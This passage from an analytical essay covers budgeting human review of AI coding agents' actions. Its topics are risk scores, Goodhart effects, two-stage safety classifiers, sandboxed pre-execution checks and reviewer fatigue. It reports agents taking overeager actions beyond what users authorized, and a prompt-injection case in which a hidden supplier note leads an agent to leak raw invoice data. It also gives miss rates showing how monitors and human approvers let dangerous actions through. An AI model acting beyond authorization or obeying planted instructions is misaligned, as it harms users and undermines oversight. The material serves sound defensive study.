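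The other option is to handle irreversible actions separately. Some theory for this comes from online learning, in which a system has to perform well while it is still learning. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that faces a new situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. Small risks add up quickly in such a product. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1 percent a day and 97 percent over a year.

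They require the agent to become self-sufficient, so that the share of rounds in which it asks for help shrinks toward zero. Their first result is that, in the worst case, any such agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough horizon, even if the mentor never would.

The proof divides situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk and the other carries a small one, and advice about one section is useless in the others. With 500 sections, 10,000 rounds and 50 questions, at least 450 sections remain unexplored, so the agent guesses wrong about 4,500 times. If each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 2,000, the agent has only about an 11 percent chance of getting through all the rounds safely.

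The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn when no mistake is catastrophic. The agent follows what it has learned, but asks for help when a situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. As the horizon grows, both its extra risk over the mentor's and its rate of asking shrink toward zero. The extra risk shrinks because mistakes become rare as the agent learns, and acting alone only in familiar situations keeps the risk from each mistake small.

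Plaut and colleagues also assume "local generalization", which means that advice from a similar situation is almost as safe as advice about the current one, with the extra risk being at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two situations. A small change that makes a safe command disastrous, such as a different database name, breaks this assumption unless the measure of distance treats the two commands as far apart. Their guarantee also compares the agent with its mentor, so it offers little protection unless the mentor is almost always safe. In Anthropic's study, paid testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven.

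*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, extends the guarantee to agents that must also do useful work and whose actions permanently change what they can do later. The number of questions grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where *T* is the number of rounds and *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants, that is about 1,000 questions in 10,000 rounds for one feature and about 6,600 for ten. A company with 50 reviews a day couldn't answer nearly that many. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect way to recognize unfamiliar situations.

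If no mentor is available, the agent can still decline to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that either does nothing, which causes no loss, or follows an existing policy whose losses have no limit. Harm can grow in proportion to a situation's distance from familiar ones. If that distance has an infinite average, an agent that always acts in the first round without checking it can have an infinite expected loss from that round alone. If every situation is far from the familiar ones, the agent can never learn safely whether acting would be worthwhile. For cases between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that acts only within a trusted region and whose average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero.

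For the company, this work supports sending unfamiliar actions to a person even when their estimated harm is modest, because the estimates are least reliable for those actions. It doesn't show how to allocate a fixed number of reviews, since in all three papers the agent asks or abstains whenever its rule requires it.

### Should a person always review irreversible actions?

The strongest reason to do so is that it removes most of the tail from the remaining problem. The harm from a reversible action is usually limited to the cost of undoing it plus whatever goes wrong in the meantime. The harms left in the ordinary budget therefore have a ceiling, and the moving cutoff works for them without an estimate of α. Reviewers can also leave reversible mistakes for later inspection.

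However, many ordinary actions are irreversible. Nobody can unsend an email, and a payment may be hard to recover. If 3 percent of the company's 10,000 daily actions are irreversible, its reviewers face 300 compulsory reviews a day and have time for 50. They will probably start approving actions out of habit. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, but Anthropic suspects that many users had stopped reading them.

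Irreversibility is also a poor guide to harm. A status message can't be unsent, even if it is trivial. A change to a folder's access rights can be reversed in a second, but by then somebody may have copied everything in the folder. The same command can also be harmless or destructive depending on the circumstances. Discarding changes in a code repository does no harm if all the work is saved, but can destroy a week's work if it isn't. So Anthropic's classifier checks the repository's state before such a command, and checks whether the destination is public or private before code leaves the machine.

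The objections apply more to a broad rule than to a narrow one. The company could require review only for actions that are irreversible and could do serious damage, and it could reduce the number of such actions by making more mistakes reversible, with backups, a delay before messages go out and a trash folder that keeps deleted files for a month. The company can also forbid some actions outright. Anthropic's classifier should never approve sending code or secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to do this has to leave automatic mode or run the command manually. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

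Suppose these measures leave an average of 20 compulsory reviews a day. If the actions requiring them arrive independently, there will be more than 28 on about one day in 30. Setting aside 28 reviews leaves 22 for everything else, so the starting cutoff for ordinary actions tightens from the worst 0.50 percent to the worst 0.22 percent. Late in the day, reviewers can use any leftover reserved reviews on ordinary actions.

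On days when 28 isn't enough, nobody will have time to look at some irreversible actions. If those go ahead by default, the protection fails on the busiest days. The company should make irreversible actions wait until a person approves them. A shortage of reviewers then causes delay, which does its own harm when the waiting action is an urgent payment or a security fix, but a manager can see a growing queue and send somebody to help.

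## Scoring agent actions before a person sees them

The calculations for light and heavy tails assumed that the reviewer can see how much harm an action would do before she uses a review on it. In practice she sees a risk score, and an agent about to wipe a customer database could get the same score of 80 as one clearing out temporary files. The caseworker's rule still works if the company converts each score into an expected harm, but that expected harm can be surprising when the harms or the scoring errors have a heavy tail.

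### Expected harm and the cutoff

As Pokharel and colleagues suggest for a caseworker with an imperfect signal, the reviewer can compare the expected gain, given the score, with the cutoff. Let *H* be the harm an action would do, *c* the harm from blocking it, and *s* its score. Assume that a review reveals *H*, so that she blocks only when *H* is larger than *c*. The expected gain from a review is then

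g(s) = E[(H − c)+ | s],

and she should review the action if g(s) is at least the cutoff. If blocking does no harm, g(s) is the expected harm given the score.

Suppose that one in 20 actions with a certain score would do $10,000 of harm, that the others are harmless, and that each block costs the company $600. Blocking all of them unseen would lose $100 per action on average, because the expected harm is only $500. Having a person review them would gain $470 per action on average, because the company would pay the $600 only when a block prevents $10,000 of harm. The company therefore does better if its software refers these actions to a person than if it blocks them automatically.

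The company computes the cutoff as before, with g(s) in place of the gain, so how long she should wait depends on the tail of the *expected* harms. If actions with the highest possible score do $5,000 of harm on average, the cutoff can't exceed $5,000, and she should behave as if harms had a ceiling, even if the harms themselves follow a power law with α = 1.1. If the score is useless, every action has the same expected harm, and she might as well review the first 50 of the day.

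Pokharel and colleagues expect the result about units to hold if the scoring errors grow in proportion to the gains, since the expected harms and the cutoff then grow by the same factor. They say it is unclear whether the result holds when the errors stay the same size, and it holds in some small examples but fails in others.

Suppose an action is equally likely to do no harm or $2,000 of harm, and its score is equally likely to be $1,000 too high or $1,000 too low. A score of $3,000 means certain harm, a score of −$1,000 means none, and a score of $1,000 could mean either. If the reviewer has one review left and two more actions will follow this one, her cutoff is an expected harm of $1,250. Only a score of $3,000 meets it, which happens a quarter of the time. If harmful actions instead do $4,000 of harm and the errors stay at $1,000, every score identifies the harm exactly. The cutoff rises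 to $3,000, but she reviews half the time because the scores are clearer.

If improvements and errors both follow bell curves, fixed-size errors don't change how often the caseworker overrides. The expected improvement given the signal also follows a bell curve, and although the errors make that curve narrower, its width doesn't affect the override rate.

### Heavy-tailed harms and heavy-tailed errors

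Suppose again that a score is the true harm plus an error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the same sum in language model training, where the score is a reward and the true quantity is the value of the model's output. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise proves that the effect of selecting on a flawed measure depends critically on the tail of its error.

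Two theorems by Kwa and colleagues apply to risk scores, with harm in place of value. Both assume that harm is independent of the score's error and that average harm is finite. If the error has a heavy tail and harm has a sufficiently lighter one, the average harm among actions scoring above *t* approaches the average for all actions as *t* rises, so a very high score gives no useful information. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential distribution's and harm has no upper limit, the average harm above *t* grows without bound as *t* rises.

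Power laws show where the line falls. Let harm exceed *t* with probability t^(−α) and let the error exceed *t* with probability t^(−β). When a sum of two such quantities is very large, usually only one of them is large. The share of scores above *t* that reflect a real harm of that size is therefore about

t^(−α) / (t^(−α) + t^(−β)) = 1 / (1 + t^(α−β)).

The real ones average α/(α−1) times *t*, and the false ones do about the average harm of all actions. This gives the following, with harm in dollars and a minimum of $1 for both harm and error:

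| Tail index of harm (α) and error (β) | Average harm, all actions | Scores above $100: share real | Scores above $100: average harm | Scores above $10,000: share real | Scores above $10,000: average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 2 | $3 | 91% | $270 | 99% | $29,700 |
| 2 and 1.5 | $2 | 9% | $20 | 1% | $200 |
| 3 and 1.5 | $1.50 | 0.1% | $1.70 | 0.0001% | $1.50 |

The highest scores are nearly all real when harm has the heavier tail, and nearly all mistakes when the error does. Even in the second case, they may still deserve review. In the second row, 99 of 100 scores above $10,000 are false, but these actions do a hundred times the average harm because the rare real one is so large. High scores become useless only when α exceeds β by more than 1, as in the last row.

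The last row also shows that average harm can fall as the score rises. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the essay that grew into the paper by Kwa and colleagues, plots a similar case in which the true value rises with the score and then declines. The essay doesn't deal with reviewers, but in such a case they should use their reviews on actions with middling scores.

The weakest assumption is independence, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to fail in practice. A comment under the essay gives an example where true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary cases with a large error, so their average true value levels off near 1. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 everywhere, the average would keep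 rising with the score. Making a classifier more accurate only on the worst actions can therefore make its highest scores less informative.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyzes a case in which large errors tend to accompany small harms. In that case, average harm falls toward zero as the score rises, so the actions with the highest scores are the safest on average. If the error has a tail index of 1.5, doubling the score divides the average harm by about 2.8.

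Something similar can happen to software that reacts to alarming words. Turan's test set included 12 harmless actions that look dangerous, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages, and 23 disguised or hostile actions, such as a deletion command hidden in encoded text. To catch every dangerous action in the set, his guard had to flag nearly every harmless one.

### A two-stage classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a classifier in everyday use that screens an agent's actions. Some actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, skip the classifier. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through up to two stages. In the first, a language model answers yes or no without reasoning and is told to err toward blocking. Only flagged actions reach the second stage, where the model reviews the same information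 but reasons before deciding. In both stages, it sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous.

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

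An overeager action serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorized. The 17 percent miss rate is imprecise because it is based on only 52 such actions. If nine were missed, the 95 percent interval is about 9 to 30 percent.

Anthropic's system blocks flagged actions and lets the agent try another approach, but a company could send them to its reviewers instead. Suppose 10 of the company's 10,000 daily agent actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would flag about 860 actions, 9 of them dangerous. Both stages together would flag about 48, 8 of them dangerous, which fits within the 50 reviews.

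The second stage lets about one more dangerous action through each day, but it helps the reviewer find many more. If she picked 50 of the first stage's 860 flags at random, she would find a dangerous action about every other day, whereas with the second stage's shorter list she sees about eight every day. The first stage's longer list is better only if the company can examine at least 760 actions a day.

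These numbers depend on how many actions are dangerous, which the company doesn't know in advance. With one dangerous action a day, about one in 49 flagged actions is dangerous. With 100 a day, the two stages flag about 123 actions, and the reviewer has to choose among them. To do that, she needs an estimate of harm for each one, because she can't tell from a yes-or-no flag which are worst.

The remaining problem is that nobody sees two of the dangerous actions. A miss rate measures the share of actions missed, not their harm, so it is a poor guide to how much damage gets through when harms are heavy-tailed. Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Actions missed for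 this reason are not necessarily less harmful than the ones the classifier catches.

It would therefore help to score damage and consent separately. If an action would do $20,000 of damage and there is a 10 percent chance that the user hasn't authorized it, the expected harm is $2,000. A classifier that checks only whether the user probably agreed would let the action through. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) also treats the risk as one of authorization. It reports that removing the statement of consent from otherwise matched test prompts raised Claude Code's rate of overeager actions from 0.0 to 17.1 percent.

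### Newer results and better evidence

Anthropic published newer figures in August 2026. The classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a study and missed the other 11 percent. In a separate test with attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, mainly because Anthropic gave it more context. The 17, 11 and 7 percent miss rates come from different kinds of dangerous actions, so they don't show a trend. Anthropic gave no new false-alarm rate, so the count of 48 flags can't be updated.

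OpenAI's screen sends far fewer actions to people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can change. A second agent checked the other 720 and denied seven. The coding agent found a safer way to continue after four of these denials, and only three reached the user.

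With such a screen, the company in the running example would have 47 reviews to spare, but it shouldn't conclude that its agents are safe. The second agent denied 90.3 percent of overeager actions in a synthetic test, so some get through, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that the second agent never sees what happens inside the sandbox. The company could use the spare reviews to check actions that the screen let pass.

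Better evidence can also improve a score. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that clears old build files and recompiles a program. If a configuration file in the workspace has different contents, the same command deletes the source code and its history. A classifier that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what it changes, reads or tries to send, and gives a short report to a language model. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. They tested Caper on 102 tasks with harm hidden inside an ordinary-looking tool, and on 102 matching tasks with the same command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8 percent of the dangerous tasks under Caper, compared with 35.3 to 94.1 percent under six other systems, and Caper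 blocked 1.0 percent of the harmless tasks. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7 percent under Caper and at least 14.8 percent under the others.

The six systems include Claude Code's automatic mode, but Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the comparison doesn't measure the product Anthropic sells. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so it cuts off outside network access. A company therefore can't test payments or outgoing messages this way and still has to judge them before they go out.

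### Disagreement about what is risky

These error rates all depend on someone's judgment of which actions are dangerous. Turan had three AI personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, label 125 agent actions as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. Their agreement was κ = 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The pragmatic persona labeled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labeled only 45 safe.

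This is weak evidence about people, because Turan gave the personas different attitudes to risk and chose many of the actions because they were hard to judge. Human annotators have agreed more closely on other material. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people gave the same safety label to 70 of 84 agent actions, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.759, after the researchers had dropped some ambiguous scenarios. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two professionals judged the outputs of phone-operating agents and reached a κ of about 0.75.

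A low κ may also matter less for a fixed budget than it seems. The pragmatic persona considered 38 actions unsafe and the cautious one 80. Suppose the two rank the actions identically and differ only in their cutoffs, so that all 38 are among the 80. The κ for their safe-or-unsafe labels would still be only 0.39. A reviewer with 50 reviews needs to know which actions are worst, but doesn't need an exact definition of "safe". A company could test whether its staff agree on the ranking by asking them which action in each of several pairs has the higher expected harm. If the rankings also conflict, for instance because one manager cares most about leaked data and another about downtime, the company has to decide how to weigh those harms before anyone can compute a cutoff.

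### Harm that builds up over permitted steps

Scoring actions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from a sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file breaks the user's restriction.

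In their November 2026 study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about such requests, half of which were harmful. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
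| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points has a 95 percent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The statement did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either of the last two interfaces. Professional reviewers who rarely see a harmful request might do better or worse than these volunteers.

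The scoring software also needs a record of the agent's earlier actions. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent used to make each new file. It detected 95.0 percent of violations that were visible in a single action and 86.2 percent of those that built up over several. Without its record of earlier steps, it detected only 20.0 percent of the violations that built up over several actions. When the monitor could block actions, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

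Adding up the scores of individual steps can't replace such a record, because the risk of a run also depends on whether its steps tend to fail together. Suppose each of 20 steps has a 1 percent chance of going wrong. About 18 percent of runs contain at least one failure if the failures are independent, but only 1 percent do if they all occur in the same runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that errors in real agent runs are linked in this way, and that averaging over whole runs can hide overconfidence in the later steps. A company should therefore check its scores separately for early and late actions.

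Hossain and colleagues' monitor returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete. With part of the log missing, blocking every unknown case cut the completion rate for harmless tasks to 76.7 percent. The researchers suggest sending these cases to a person with a note of what is missing. Each case would use up a review, so a company with patchy logs would have fewer reviews left for actions its software can score.

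## Measuring how much reviewer attention there is to spend

A budget of 50 reviews counts every review equally, and the cutoff calculations assume that reviewers stop every dangerous action they examine. In the largest experiment on people approving an agent's actions, most participants approved the dangerous action, and those who had already answered many prompts did even worse. To estimate how much harm 50 reviews would prevent, a company needs to know its reviewers' catch rate, which is the share of the dangerous actions they review that they stop.

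### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026, when it made its automatic classifier the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

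The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. They stopped about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

Most of this failure would remain if reviewers never got tired, because the testers missed five commands in six even early in a session.

The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have been less careful than at work, though knowing they were being watched could have made them more careful. Anthropic was also comparing people with its own product. It doesn't report how many testers saw the command early or late, or whether the timing was random. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, part of the drop from 17 to 5 percent was not caused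 by fatigue. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, nevertheless agrees that constant confirmation requests don't make people behave safely.

The published counts also suggest that people tend to miss the same commands the classifier misses. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands it let through (5 percent) and 137 of the 937 it blocked (15 percent). If their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. A company that uses spare reviews to check actions its screen let pass should therefore expect those reviews to catch little.

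### Why other studies find better reviewers

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action by hand blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that overreached.

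| Study | Harmful or unauthorized requests | Share that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Half | 45% to 76%, depending on the interface |

One plausible explanation is that people look harder when there is more to find, but the tasks also differed. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions, and their decisions varied with the consequences: 88 percent approved an unrequested call to the airport, 35 percent let the agent read recent bank transactions, and 21 percent let it post publicly that the user was traveling. Anthropic's testers had to spot a bad command among routine ones.

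A company should therefore measure its reviewers' catch rate on the kind of request they handle, with dangerous requests about as rare as in the real queue. If the two-stage classifier refers eight dangerous actions a day, a reviewer with a catch rate of 17 percent stops one or two of them, and a reviewer with a catch rate of 76 percent stops six. That difference is far larger than the loss from using the simple k/n rule, so the company should put more effort into the catch rate than into refining the cutoff.

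Fewer prompts don't automatically make people more careful. For a second group of Yan's participants, a model handled 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to them, including all seven unauthorized ones. This group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds for the group that saw all 18, but approved 46 percent of the unauthorized actions, compared with 40 percent. Eighteen prompts may be too few for fatigue to matter.

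A third group wrote rules in advance, which could have saved attention by settling some decisions beforehand. But they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unauthorized actions referred to them.

### How people approve actions in real work

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents but only 3 percent of its requests to approve a single action. A user can compare a plan with what she wanted before the work starts, whereas a command comes in the middle of the work and its purpose may not be obvious. Similarly, in the real coding sessions logged in *SWE-chat* (2026), the agent's request to leave planning mode makes up 0.1 percent of its tool calls but 14.7 percent of last calls, which suggests that users often interrupt just before execution.

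The 39 percent suggests that people still evaluate plans after they have stopped evaluating prompts. It is not a catch rate, though, because people also reject plans when they would prefer another approach.

Many users have also chosen settings that reduce the prompts they see. By June 2026, 62 percent had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. The 3 percent rejection rate covers only the prompts users still see.

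Experience changes how people supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets these differences as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

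That may be right, though people who stay for 750 sessions probably differed from other users to begin with. Most interruptions have little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 percent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption rate of 9 percent is therefore weak evidence of how often these users would stop a harmful command.

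Independent studies rely mostly on developers' self-reports. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61 percent. Developers who knew of at least one security incident or worrying practice were more likely than the rest to often approve something without close review (70 percent compared with 43 percent), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents.

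Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48 percent said they read them carefully, 34 percent skim them, and 21 percent approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also described approving commands without examining them. Under time pressure, they cared more about finishing the task than about how the agent had produced the result.

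*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has the best record of reviewers' behavior over months. It covers 400 people who together reviewed agents' proposed code changes 11,429 times on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth, and comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

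The agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They favor habituation as the explanation because the people whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. This pattern is suggestive, but better code would also need fewer comments.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. In the GitHub data, however, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because changes waited longer in the queue. To use this signal, a company has to record when a reviewer opens a request, not only when it arrived.

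Sometimes more reviewer attention wouldn't help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen their combined effect, so users do fewer reviews and have more information for each one.

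### How many actions to refer

The two catch rates from Anthropic's experiment allow a rough calculation. Suppose a reviewer catches 17 percent of dangerous actions during her first 50 prompts and 5 percent after that. If one dangerous action sits at a random place among 500 prompts, she stops it with probability

(50 × 17% + 450 × 5%) / 500 ≈ 6%.

Now suppose that a screen cuts the 500 prompts to 50 and passes on 83 percent of dangerous actions, the rate Anthropic's two-stage classifier achieved in its test on real overeager actions. She stops the dangerous one with probability 0.83 × 17%, or about 14 percent. Although the screen misses about one dangerous action in six, she stops more than twice as many as she would without it. A screen that makes the same cut would beat showing her everything if it passed on more than about 36 percent of dangerous actions.

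The screen has to be better than chance at picking out dangerous actions. If it picked its 50 prompts at random, it would send the reviewer only a tenth of the dangerous actions, and she would stop fewer than 2 percent.

Turan ran a fuller version as a simulation in June 2026, using his 125 scored agent actions. His simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until she reaches her capacity, a set number of reviews. Each further review lowers her catch rate by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20 percent. He varied the share of actions that the guard referred to her.

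| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to refer | Dangerous actions let through at the best share | Let through when everything is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's model, referring everything is worse than referring about two-thirds, because harmless referrals tire the reviewer. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people. He acknowledges this and claims only the shape of the result, not its level. He also assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, whereas Anthropic's fresh testers missed most of what they should have caught.

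The best share to refer, 64 percent here, also depends on how common dangerous actions are and how informative the guard's scores are. In Turan's test set, 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous or needed approval, and referring 64 percent means referring 80, about as many as deserved it. In a queue where one action in a thousand is dangerous, the best share would be far lower. If the guard's scores contained no information, referring more would never increase the number of misses in this model, because every extra review would add a catch rate of at least 20 percent to the total.

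*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses a curve that includes a warm-up. A simulated expert classifying images might start at 90 percent accuracy, improve to 100 percent, and then decline toward 70 percent as cases pile up. Software that tracks the expert's workload when choosing which images to refer beats software that assumes constant accuracy. This curve is an assumption too, though it draws on psychological research. Anthropic's two figures are the closest thing to a measured curve for the review of agents' actions.

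### A stock, a supply that refills, or a price

The caseworker has a fixed stock of *K* overrides. A fixed stock suits a reviewer's single working day, because she can't carry unused examinations over to the next day.

Over a longer period the supply of overrides refills, for example when a colleague finishes another job and takes over part of the queue. Pokharel and colleagues remark that their result about units should still hold if a random number of overrides arrives in each period, independently of the gains, but they leave the formal treatment to later work. The value of the future is then an average over the possible refills, and the scale of the gains still cancels.

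A likely refill also lowers the cutoff. In the two-period example with an average improvement of 10 points, the caseworker with one override needed a gain of 5 points to use it in the first period. If she has an even chance of receiving another override before the second period, the cutoff falls to 2.5 points. The saved override is still worth 5 points if no new one arrives, but it is worth nothing if one does, because she can use only one in the last period. If all the gains doubled, the cutoff would rise to 5 points and the probability of overriding would stay the same.

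The result fails if refills depend on dollar amounts. Suppose a manager adds reviewers whenever the day's losses pass $100,000. If every harm doubled, help would arrive sooner, and the reviewer could intervene more often.

The third possibility is a price. The company can have as many reviews as it likes but pays for each one, say $9 for nine minutes of a reviewer who costs $60 an hour. Nobody has to save anything, so the cutoff no longer depends on the time left or the tail. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give the rule for one decision. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is right. Acting without review costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error on average, and referring costs the price of a review. The agent should therefore refer when

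1 − p > cost of a review / cost of an error.

If an error would cost $900, the agent should refer the case to a reviewer once the chance of error exceeds 1 percent. If an error would cost $9,000, that threshold drops to 0.1 percent.

This rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. If she catches only a share *r* of errors, a referral saves only *r* times as much, so the right-hand side of the rule has to be divided by *r*. With a catch rate of 17 percent, an agent facing a possible $900 error should refer the case only if the chance of error is above about 6 percent. The agent should therefore refer fewer cases to poor reviewers, rather than try to make up for their missed errors by referring more.

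The rule also needs a reliable value for *p*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models and found them overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The models also differed in how sure they had to be before acting. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to refer when its accuracy was about 53 percent, and GPT-5-nano when it was about 91 percent. A company that lets its agent decide when to ask for help should first measure how overconfident the agent is and how sure it has to be before acting.

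With a limited stock of interventions, the scale *s* cancels because the gain *sZ* and the cutoff are both proportional to it. If each intervention must instead gain at least a fixed amount *c* to be worthwhile, the rule is no longer scale-invariant. The reviewer acts when *sZ* ≥ *c*, or *Z* ≥ *c*/*s*, which becomes easier to satisfy as *s* grows.

Suppose harms are visible in advance and follow a power law with α = 1.5 and a minimum of $1. If each review costs $9, 3.7 percent of actions are worth reviewing, or about 370 a day. If every harm doubles, that number rises to about 1,050, but a reviewer with a stock of 50 reviews would still do 50.

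At 50 reviews per person, that is the difference between about 7 reviewers and 21. The price model is therefore right for deciding how many people to employ, while the stock model is right for a single afternoon, when the company can't hire more. If the company can buy extra reviews at short notice, the cutoff still moves, but it never rises above the price of an extra review, because a saved review can't be worth more than it would cost to replace.

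### What fatigue adds to the cutoff

None of these models includes the effect of one review on the next. Zhang and colleagues account for it by making the decision also depend on how many cases the person has already done. The cutoff can be made to depend on that number in the same way.

Let *h* be the harm that a perfect review of the current action would avert, and r(ℓ) the catch rate after ℓ reviews. Let W(τ, k, ℓ) be the most harm the reviewer can expect to avert with τ actions to come, counting the current one, and *k* reviews left. If she reviews the action, she averts r(ℓ)*h* on average and continues with one review fewer and a little more fatigue. She should do so when

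r(ℓ)h ≥ [W(τ−1, k, ℓ) − W(τ−1, k−1, ℓ)] + [W(τ−1, k−1, ℓ) − W(τ−1, k−1, ℓ+1)].

The first bracket is the value of a saved review. The second, the fatigue term, is the harm the reviewer fails to stop later because she is more tired. If there is a price per review, it replaces the first bracket, and the second remains.

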